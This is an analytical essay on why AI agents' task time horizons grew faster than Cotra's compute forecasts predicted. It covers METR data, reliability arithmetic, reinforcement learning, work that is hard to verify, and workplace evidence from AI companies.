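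Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption, shared by all of these estimates, that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time a human needs for it. They replaced the straight line this assumption implies with a flexible curve, fitted it to some task families and tested its predictions on the rest. The curve was more accurate than METR's method on all 12 measures. It is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so the horizon estimates change most for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

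The flat stretch makes equal steps on METR's graph hard to interpret, but Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also plotted each model's estimated ability, a score with no connection to hours. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's line may therefore track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks time. The relationship between time and difficulty could also change again beyond 30 hours, where the older suite had no tasks. If it did, horizons could grow much faster or stop growing without a matching change in ability.

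Other critics doubt that the growth is exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the data from METR's original study and concluded that a plateau was plausible. METR replies that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Horizons have continued to grow since the paper appeared in February 2026, and the November results show no plateau.

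The data are much less informative about the future than about the past. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

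## Why agents reached long tasks without the predicted compute

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, close to the 8.8 hours at the centre of Cotra's medium band. Her median estimate for training a model in that band was 3 × 10^34 FLOP. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so Cotra's estimate was more than 300 million times what they used.

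Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company's figure covers some models that advanced the frontier, and that some used considerably less compute, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as the forum user backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter in that thread points out that the figure applies only to "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could have used more, and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. Even if Opus 4.6 used ten times as much, the gap would still be a factor of 30 million.

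Cotra's figure also assumes 2020 algorithms, which had improved greatly by 2026. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At those rates, one FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as 500 to 4,000 FLOPs did in 2020.

| | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's median for the medium band, with 2020 algorithms | 3 × 10^34 |
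| The same, after the algorithmic progress she expected by 2026 | 4 × 10^33 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 |
| Their equivalent with 2020 algorithms | under 5 × 10^28 to 4 × 10^29 |

This still leaves a factor of at least 70,000.

### How much of the gap is model size

Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a single model that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, and she assumed the model would be about as large as a human brain. Opus 4.6, by comparison, completes long programming tasks about half the time. Testing her assumption about horizon length requires putting a model of realistic size into her formula.

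Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so suppose one has 100 billion parameters, performs two FLOP per parameter for each token, and handles five tokens per subjective second. F is then 10^12 instead of 10^16. With Cotra's values for K and α, the model needs about 10^12 data points. If each lasts eight hours, training takes

10^12 × 28,800 × 10^12 ≈ 3 × 10^28 FLOP

with 2020 algorithms. That is slightly less than the lowest estimate of what 10^26 FLOP is worth in 2020 terms, so for a model of this size the gap disappears. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 2 × 10^30, which is 5 to 40 times too high. Depending on a number that Anthropic keeps secret, Cotra's formula with an eight-hour horizon is either roughly right or too pessimistic by one or two orders of magnitude.

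That doesn't vindicate the assumption about horizons, because the comparison depends heavily on algorithmic progress. At 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, 10^26 FLOP is enough for 10^14 subjective seconds of experience. Even if all of that experience went into eight-hour tasks, it would cover only 3.5 billion of them, about 300 times fewer than the formula requires. A model of this size therefore can't have learned in the way the formula describes. Either developers found ways for the model to learn more from each long task, or most of the data points were short.

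The calculation sets H to eight hours only because people take eight hours to do the task. Nobody has measured the effective horizon length of frontier training, and it could be minutes. If so, the formula would be consistent with the compute that developers used, and the mistake would be setting H equal to the time people take. The medium band's 3 × 10^34 was therefore never a prediction about programming agents, and the compute used to train Claude can't refute it. That compute does rule out the simpler idea that each eight-hour skill requires a full set of eight-hour data points.

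### How small gains in reliability add up

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 that is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
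|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a single-step test, but it makes the tasks the model can complete ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that short benchmarks can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially. To double that length every seven months, developers need only halve the error rate per step in the same period.

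The formula doesn't include compute, so it doesn't show that long tasks need little of it. If ten times the compute cuts the error rate tenfold, the length of task a model can complete grows in proportion to compute, as it would with Cotra's multiplier. If it cuts the error rate only threefold, a task ten times longer needs about 125 times the compute, rather than the ten times her multiplier implies. The formula does change what the model has to practise, because the model can become more reliable at reading an error message or editing a function on tasks that last a few minutes, and then use that reliability in tasks that last all day.

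### A test of execution alone

To test whether models fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate, Sinha and colleagues removed almost every other difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model was given all the knowledge it needed, and the task required no planning.

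All the Qwen and Gemma models in the main test except the two smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones could already do each individual step.

The formula fits badly here because accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors this history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well with a long history if it was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. In logs from three more realistic agent benchmarks, Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% of failures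 followed a similar pattern, in which an agent repeated or built on its earlier mistakes.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in its history was wrong. This could be because the training rewards success over continuing a pattern, or because the model's earlier reasoning no longer appears in its history, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

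Adding up numbers is only a small part of what an agent does. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. A person taking ten seconds over each number would need about six hours, yet GPT-5's 80% time horizon on METR's original tasks was 25 minutes. Something other than slips in routine execution must have caused most of its failures on real software. Sinha and colleagues call progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their measure also counts any mistake as a failure, even if the model would have corrected it later.

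### Failure rates that fall during a task

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes, then

success rate = 2^(−t / T)

where t is the human time for the task and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do one day's work doesn't mean being able to do two. The model also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at the same speed, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

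According to this formula, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR first estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit is worse for later models, with ratios of about 0.18 for o3 and GPT-5 and under 0.1 for Opus 4.6.

The constant-rate model fits people's results worst. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight times the half-life, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.5^8, or 0.4%. Ord's essay mistakenly gives this prediction as 6.25%.

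The statistician's usual next step is to let the failure rate change over time, and Hamilton (2026) did this with a Weibull distribution. In the notation above,

success rate = 2^(−(t / T)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives Ord's model, and a κ below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated a κ below 1 for every AI model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9. The estimate for people was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for three agents with the same 50% horizon.

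| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | κ = 1 (constant rate) | κ = 0.6 (some leading models) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The last figure matches what METR's human testers achieved at 12 hours. These results persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

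High reliability looks harder to reach as a result. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a constant failure rate would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes, while a κ of 0.6 would put it below 40 seconds. Both estimates are very uncertain because Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, and Ord notes that the two curves give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20.

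Hamilton also found no clear relationship between κ and model size, whereas the overall failure rate fell a great deal. If that is right, agents reached longer tasks mainly because they failed less often at every stage, and hardly at all because the timing of their failures within a task became more like people's.

### Pretraining as a head start

An agent learns nothing from outcome rewards until it sometimes succeeds. Pretraining gets it to that point with data points that are each a single token, so only the remaining learning needs long episodes.

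Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers' other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. This is an informed judgement, not an experimental result, but the history of time horizons gives it some support. The horizon grew about a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and most of the training behind that growth was still next-token prediction.

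Pretraining can't fully explain the later progress. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, so they were about equally good at predicting unseen text before any reinforcement learning. But their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Developers can get very different agents from similar pretrained models. A better test of this explanation would apply the same reinforcement learning to a weaker pretrained model, which this comparison doesn't do.

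### Skills that carry over from shorter tasks

If planning and correcting errors are general skills, an agent that has learned them on short tasks shouldn't have to learn them again for long ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd describes a common version of this argument, which is that an agent with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. Many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially for this reason.

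The experiments on small models gave conflicting results about how far skills learned on short tasks transfer to longer ones. Frontier agents complete very long tasks, but this is evidence of transfer only if they trained on much shorter ones, and developers don't publish the length of their training tasks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives better evidence that skills don't always carry over between kinds of task. It looked for a speed-up in four measures of progress since 2023 or earlier, and found one in METR's time horizons, a general capabilities index and an index of maths benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine learning problems where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. WeirdML had only about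 a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest speed-up.

### Feedback during the task

An agent repairing the payment program can run it after every edit and read the error messages. Even if its only reward comes at the end, it can find out within seconds that an edit has failed, while the edit is still easy to undo. The agent therefore succeeds more often, which makes outcome rewards more informative during training. If the developer rewards each test that passes, the effective horizon also becomes shorter.

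The contrast with WeirdML fits this explanation, since WeirdML's limit of five submissions allows very little trial and error. But progress in maths sped up as well, and a model working through a competition problem gets no error messages. In both maths and programming, developers can check the final answer automatically. Automatic checking during training therefore probably explains more of the speed-up than feedback within each task, though that feedback could still account for much of the level that coding agents have reached.

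### Recovering from mistakes

The reliability formula assumes that every error makes the task fail. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but learns to notice and repair nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end in failure. The task length it completes half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, as much as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes, as the fall in repeated mistakes between GPT-4 and o1 suggests. The thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested could continue correctly even when their earlier steps were full of errors. In the same study, telling the Gemma models to recheck their work helped at first, but the checking filled up their context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while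 checking.

The falling failure rates, which Hamilton takes as a further sign that agents overcome problems as they work, could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Ord had already noted this in a footnote, and the Weibull fit can't distinguish the two explanations. If an agent can't do half the tasks of a certain length and finds the other half easy, it will fail early on the hard ones. Only the easy ones will then be left, so its average failure rate will fall over time even if it never repairs a mistake. METR's results for GPT-5 looked much like this, with the model always passing some tasks and always failing others of similar length.

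### More computation while the agent works

Cotra's formula covers only training compute. Agents in 2026 also use a lot of compute at run time, mostly to produce reasoning before they act, and Anthropic's figure of 10^26 doesn't include it.

Written reasoning can have a very large effect. Without it, none of the models Sinha and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-V3 with about 670 billion parameters, could add more than six numbers in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason before answering, could add more than 100. The reasoning has to happen in sequence. When the researchers used the same number of tokens to generate many separate short answers from a Gemma model and took the most common one, accuracy rose only slightly.

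Memory and tools can help by removing opportunities for error. A short program adds up 2,176 numbers perfectly, so an agent that writes one only has to get the program right. Models in the experiment also lasted longer if they could see only the most recent turns, because they no longer saw their old mistakes. That worked because the running total contains everything the model needs for the next turn. But in the payment repair, action 200 may depend on a file the agent read at action 10, so the agent would need notes or some other way to retain what it found.

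Part of the compute that forecasts expected training to require is therefore used when the agent runs. If a developer trains an agent with less compute and then lets it think for a long time, it needs that extra compute each time someone uses it for a long task.

### Whether developers paid for long tasks after all

The explanations so far all imply that long tasks need less compute than Cotra's formula predicts. A rival explanation is that long tasks do need that much compute, and that developers supplied it by increasing reinforcement learning very quickly from a low base. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining in 2024 and then grew tenfold a year relative to it. Time horizons could also grow tenfold a year, in proportion to reinforcement learning compute, as Cotra's multiplier implies. After two years, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pretraining,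 and it could then grow little faster than the developer's total compute.

On this view, the recent growth is a one-time catch-up. Doubling every 3.6 months for two years multiplies the horizon by about 100, compared with 11 at the old pace of doubling every seven months. Agents would keep the resulting ninefold lead over the old trend, equal to almost two years of growth at the old pace, but their horizon would then grow at roughly that pace again.

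The dates mostly support a role for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in its general index became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons became 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The April date is a few months too early, but estimates of this kind are easily off by that much. In the analysis of four measures, Epoch AI predicted later results best by fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

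More reinforcement learning, more compute at run time and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI can't separate their effects. The forum writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, there is less need to attribute the late-2025 speedup to AI agents accelerating research. That pattern would also explain why growth at the frontier hasn't slowed yet, since Anthropic's speedup began well after OpenAI's.

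The weak point of this account is the amount of compute. Anthropic's total of under 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, so most of its 2026 models can't have had an enormous amount of it. If half of the 10^26 went to reinforcement learning for the same 100-billion-parameter model, and a task that takes a person an hour and a half takes a million tokens, as Ord guesses, then generating one episode would take 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The budget would cover at most 250 million episodes, and fewer after counting the compute needed to learn from them. Cotra's formula gives a trillion. The compute per episode may well have risen with the length of the task, but developers used far fewer episodes than she assumed, as one would expect if pretraining had already taught the models most of what they needed.

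### What the pretraining data add

New data on pretraining complicate the forecast of a slowdown. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, it would fall as much in roughly half a year as it did from 2022 to early 2026.

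This break came well over a year after time horizons began to grow faster, so better pretraining can't have caused the speed-up of 2024 and 2025. Reinforcement learning and run-time compute remain the most likely causes. Since February 2026, pretraining may have contributed part of the growth. A better pretrained model succeeds more often at the start of reinforcement learning, so it learns more from each long episode. Horizons could therefore keep growing quickly even after spending on reinforcement learning levels off.

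One objection is that the break may itself be a catch-up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden drop in loss came from applying two years of ordinary research at once, along with compute it hadn't been able to use. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain. If it is right, pretraining has also had a one-time boost, and the fast decline in loss won't last.

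General measures of capability also don't show the same break. On December 5, METR proposed a possible explanation, which Techkoll described in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that loss doesn't capture this skill. This fits the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but different capability.

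The catch-up account predicts that the doubling time METR measures will lengthen towards seven months once reinforcement learning takes a large share of compute at every leading company, unless better pretraining or algorithms compensate. In November 2026 the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

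## Whether the growth carries over to work that is hard to check

The software tasks on METR's graph are checkable, so a narrower form of Cotra's assumption may still hold despite the rapid growth measured on them, namely that learning is expensive where feedback is slow, costly or ambiguous. A new research direction can take a year to produce results. A developer may have to pay for a very large training run to find out whether a change to it works. No program can check whether a philosophical argument is good, and competent readers disagree about it. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and maths but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

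If this narrower assumption is right, agents should do best on work that is easiest to check and improve more slowly on other work. But agents could also do badly on ordinary work for reasons unrelated to learning. An employee's request may be vague or leave out things that colleagues know, and the employee may judge the result more strictly than a test program. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, and automatic scoring is only one of them.

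### Software that an agent can test for itself

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looks at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are as easy as possible to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. He estimated that on March 1, 2026, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, with a budget about equal to the cost of a person doing the same work. This is around 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, compared with the factor of about four he had expected, and he considered a factor of well over 100 plausible.

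The agent first writes a large set of tests. It then changes the program, runs the tests, fixes what failed and repeats. A bad decision wastes some time, but the next round of tests usually exposes it. If an agent can always find and repair its errors, extra steps take more time but don't lower its chance of success.

When work is easy to check, agents benefit both during training and while they do the task. Greenblatt separated the two effects by considering a middle group of tasks, which a developer can score but the agent can't easily check for itself. He thought the gap between easily checked tasks and this middle group was much larger than the gap between the middle group and tasks that nobody can easily check. If he is right, much of the agents' advantage on checkable software tasks comes from feedback while they work, which Cotra's multiplier doesn't cover.

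His estimates are personal judgements from a small number of runs, and he kept the details of the main tasks private. In two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. He also gave them an AI research task that was easy to verify but involved improving something already well optimised. They made a few days' to a little over a week's progress on it. Easy verification wasn't enough because they were poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

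### Differences between checkable domains

Horizons also vary widely among tasks that are all easy to score. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For software, maths contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. For computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap is a lag of almost two years.

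Slow or ambiguous feedback doesn't explain that gap. OSWorld's developers found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined on their benchmark, one of the two for computer use. METR notes that this may not explain the similar results on the other, WebArena. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly than anything else METR examined, with a doubling time of about 20 months, but METR had to use a different method to measure it.

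In some domains, length hardly affects difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours. That horizon would be a very poor measure of what the model could do, so METR left video out of its main comparison.

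METR expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, but it didn't know how much easier, or whether agents' time horizons on real work were shorter by a constant factor or growing more slowly.

### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some work that is hard to check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. It also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful or the two verdicts cover different designs. The second result suggests that models improved over the year, but verdicts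 like these don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had also used a test of this kind, based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September.

Anthropic researchers and a fellow in the company's training programme ran a similar test on AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026, *TASTE*). Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, limited to those where the researchers felt strongly confident in their preference. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, while human researchers would agree with the preferences an estimated 77% of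 the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way, so it may have done little better than chance.

A feedback bottleneck fits these results better than missing context or vague instructions. The model has the arguments or proposals in front of it, and vague instructions are unlikely to be the problem when the task is to choose the better of two proposals. Comparing two short proposals is a quick task by METR's measure, but finding out which one would have led to better research could take months. A task can therefore have a short time horizon and a very long effective horizon. However, the benchmark measures agreement with a particular group of researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals are better.

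The 77% figure also gives a rough idea of how much ambiguity increases the number of verdicts a developer needs. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model using human verdicts that are right 77% of the time. The wrong verdicts cancel out some of the right ones, shrinking the apparent difference between the versions to 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 of its true size. The developer then needs about 1 / 0.54², or 3.4, times as many verdicts to detect the difference. This multiplier is small compared with the thousandfold range of each of Cotra's horizon bands. The time experienced researchers spent on each verdict is probably a bigger obstacle, since a program can test a patch in seconds.

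The results in political science are more mixed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The narrower assumption predicts this pattern, because a reader can compare a study's design with established methods right away, while the value of a question may take years to become clear. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis that found much faster progress, with models' "experimental research taste" doubling every three months since December 2025 and now exceeding that of human experts. "Taste" probably means different things in these tests, so the results don't show that judgment in general is improving slowly.

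METR has seen a similar contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions in the difficult software tasks, a separate weakness that could lower its success rate even on checkable work. METR (2026) later called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks.

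Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't carry over well between fields. He estimated that pretraining progresses perhaps two to three times slower than AI overall. If his explanation is right, the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 should make judgment improve faster, even without better feedback on judgment tasks.

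### Tasks set by OpenAI's own staff

AI companies have also begun to publish how well agents do their employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) covers research tasks that staff delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates calculated from these shares with METR's formula, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric mean of the endpoints of its range.

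| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The same data can support very different descriptions of progress. In this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. However, two success rates are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them.

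OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed over this period. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents could handle, which would make the agents' progress look faster than it was. They may also have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide progress. A researcher who always delegates tasks at the limit of an agent's ability would see about the same success rate every month, even if the agent improved.

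Requiring agents to work without help is also a strict standard. The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's previous report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes. OpenAI announced in the report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet this definition and still fail at most half-day tasks when nobody helps it.

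Agents' success at different types of work doesn't closely follow how easy the work is to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Code is usually easier to test than most research work, so if success depended only on feedback, agents should have done better on the coding tasks. Greenblatt suggests that the success rate on coding tasks may be low because software that does many things at once, or relies on complicated algorithms, is hard to build through small, tested changes, and inference software often does both.

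In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still often criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents were therefore contributing some ideas by late 2026.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that workplace data contradict forecasts based on METR's graph. He used figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to estimate the longest tasks that agents could complete with 80% reliability inside each company. His published ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The rough calculation above gives 16 minutes for OpenAI.

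He then estimated the same models' horizons on METR's tasks from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general measure of capability. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the internal figures are still 12 and nine minutes, the estimated horizons are between six and seven hours. Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177. These are about four times larger because they compare the internal figures with the horizon of the best model available anywhere, an estimated 26.7 hours on September 1.

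Naam lists three objections from critics. The first is that the ECI may not be the right measure. It combines many benchmarks, so converting it into hours adds error, and METR's 80% horizons were already doubtful. But a large gap remains when horizons are compared at 50% reliability, without the ECI. METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, which is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October data. That comparison assumes OpenAI's researchers were using models of about the same strength.

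Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain the fourfold difference between the two sets of ratios, but not the 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves. Anthropic's own figures don't settle the question either. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI and for redacting much of the evidence METR reviewed at the company.

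Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for the 80% figures. An employee may ask for something that can't be done, or that requires access the agent doesn't have. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. If that were true of OpenAI's October data, leaving out the impossible tasks would raise the success rates from 46% and 35% to 57.5% and 44%, and would almost triple the implied 80% horizon, from 16 minutes to 44. The one-fifth share is hypothetical, but the example shows that an 80% horizon for messy work can depend heavily on how many of the tasks are impossible.

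METR and OpenAI also appear to measure human time differently. METR times newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's task lengths seem to refer to its own researchers, who know the code and the purpose of the work. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, 12 minutes of an OpenAI researcher's time corresponds to between 1 and 3.6 hours on METR's scale, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

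This correction overlaps with the previous one, because missing context can make a task impossible for an agent, so the two can't simply be multiplied. Together they could still explain most of the gap, and they would bring it closer to Greenblatt's estimate that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read METR's graph as the length of work an employer can hand over unsupervised. But they aren't strong evidence that slow or ambiguous feedback keeps agents from learning, because they don't separate hard-to-check tasks from tasks where the agent lacked information.

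Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for the future. If workplace horizons stayed 33 times shorter than METR's but doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they would stay about 18 months behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's between June and October. The March and October success rates also imply much slower growth at 80% reliability, but at 50% they imply a doubling time of five months, not far from METR's. Greenblatt, writing months earlier, didn't think the gap for internal tasks was growing rapidly.

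A company could separate the explanations by giving an agent the same internal tasks under three conditions: with only the employee's original request, with the background a colleague would know added, and with both that background and a set of tests to run. If the background closed most of the gap, better documentation and access would let agents do much more of this work without further training. If the tests closed most of it, agents would remain much weaker wherever nobody can write tests.

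## How forecasts built on horizons have fared

In Cotra's 2020 model, a longer horizon made training more expensive and delayed transformative AI. Since 2025, forecasters have mostly treated a longer horizon as a sign of progress. They take the time horizon on METR's graph and ask how much further it has to rise. None of the forecast events has happened yet, so the dates can't be scored, but some of the inputs and some short-range predictions have already turned out wrong.

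### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. Two years later she gave it 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

She had argued for long training horizons because she thought meta-learning, or training a model to learn new skills quickly, would be necessary. This had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that such training took less compute than she had thought, but she was less convinced it was necessary. She reasoned that a model that automates most of machine learning research would speed up AI progress many times over, and could then help develop efficient learners. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, automated AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

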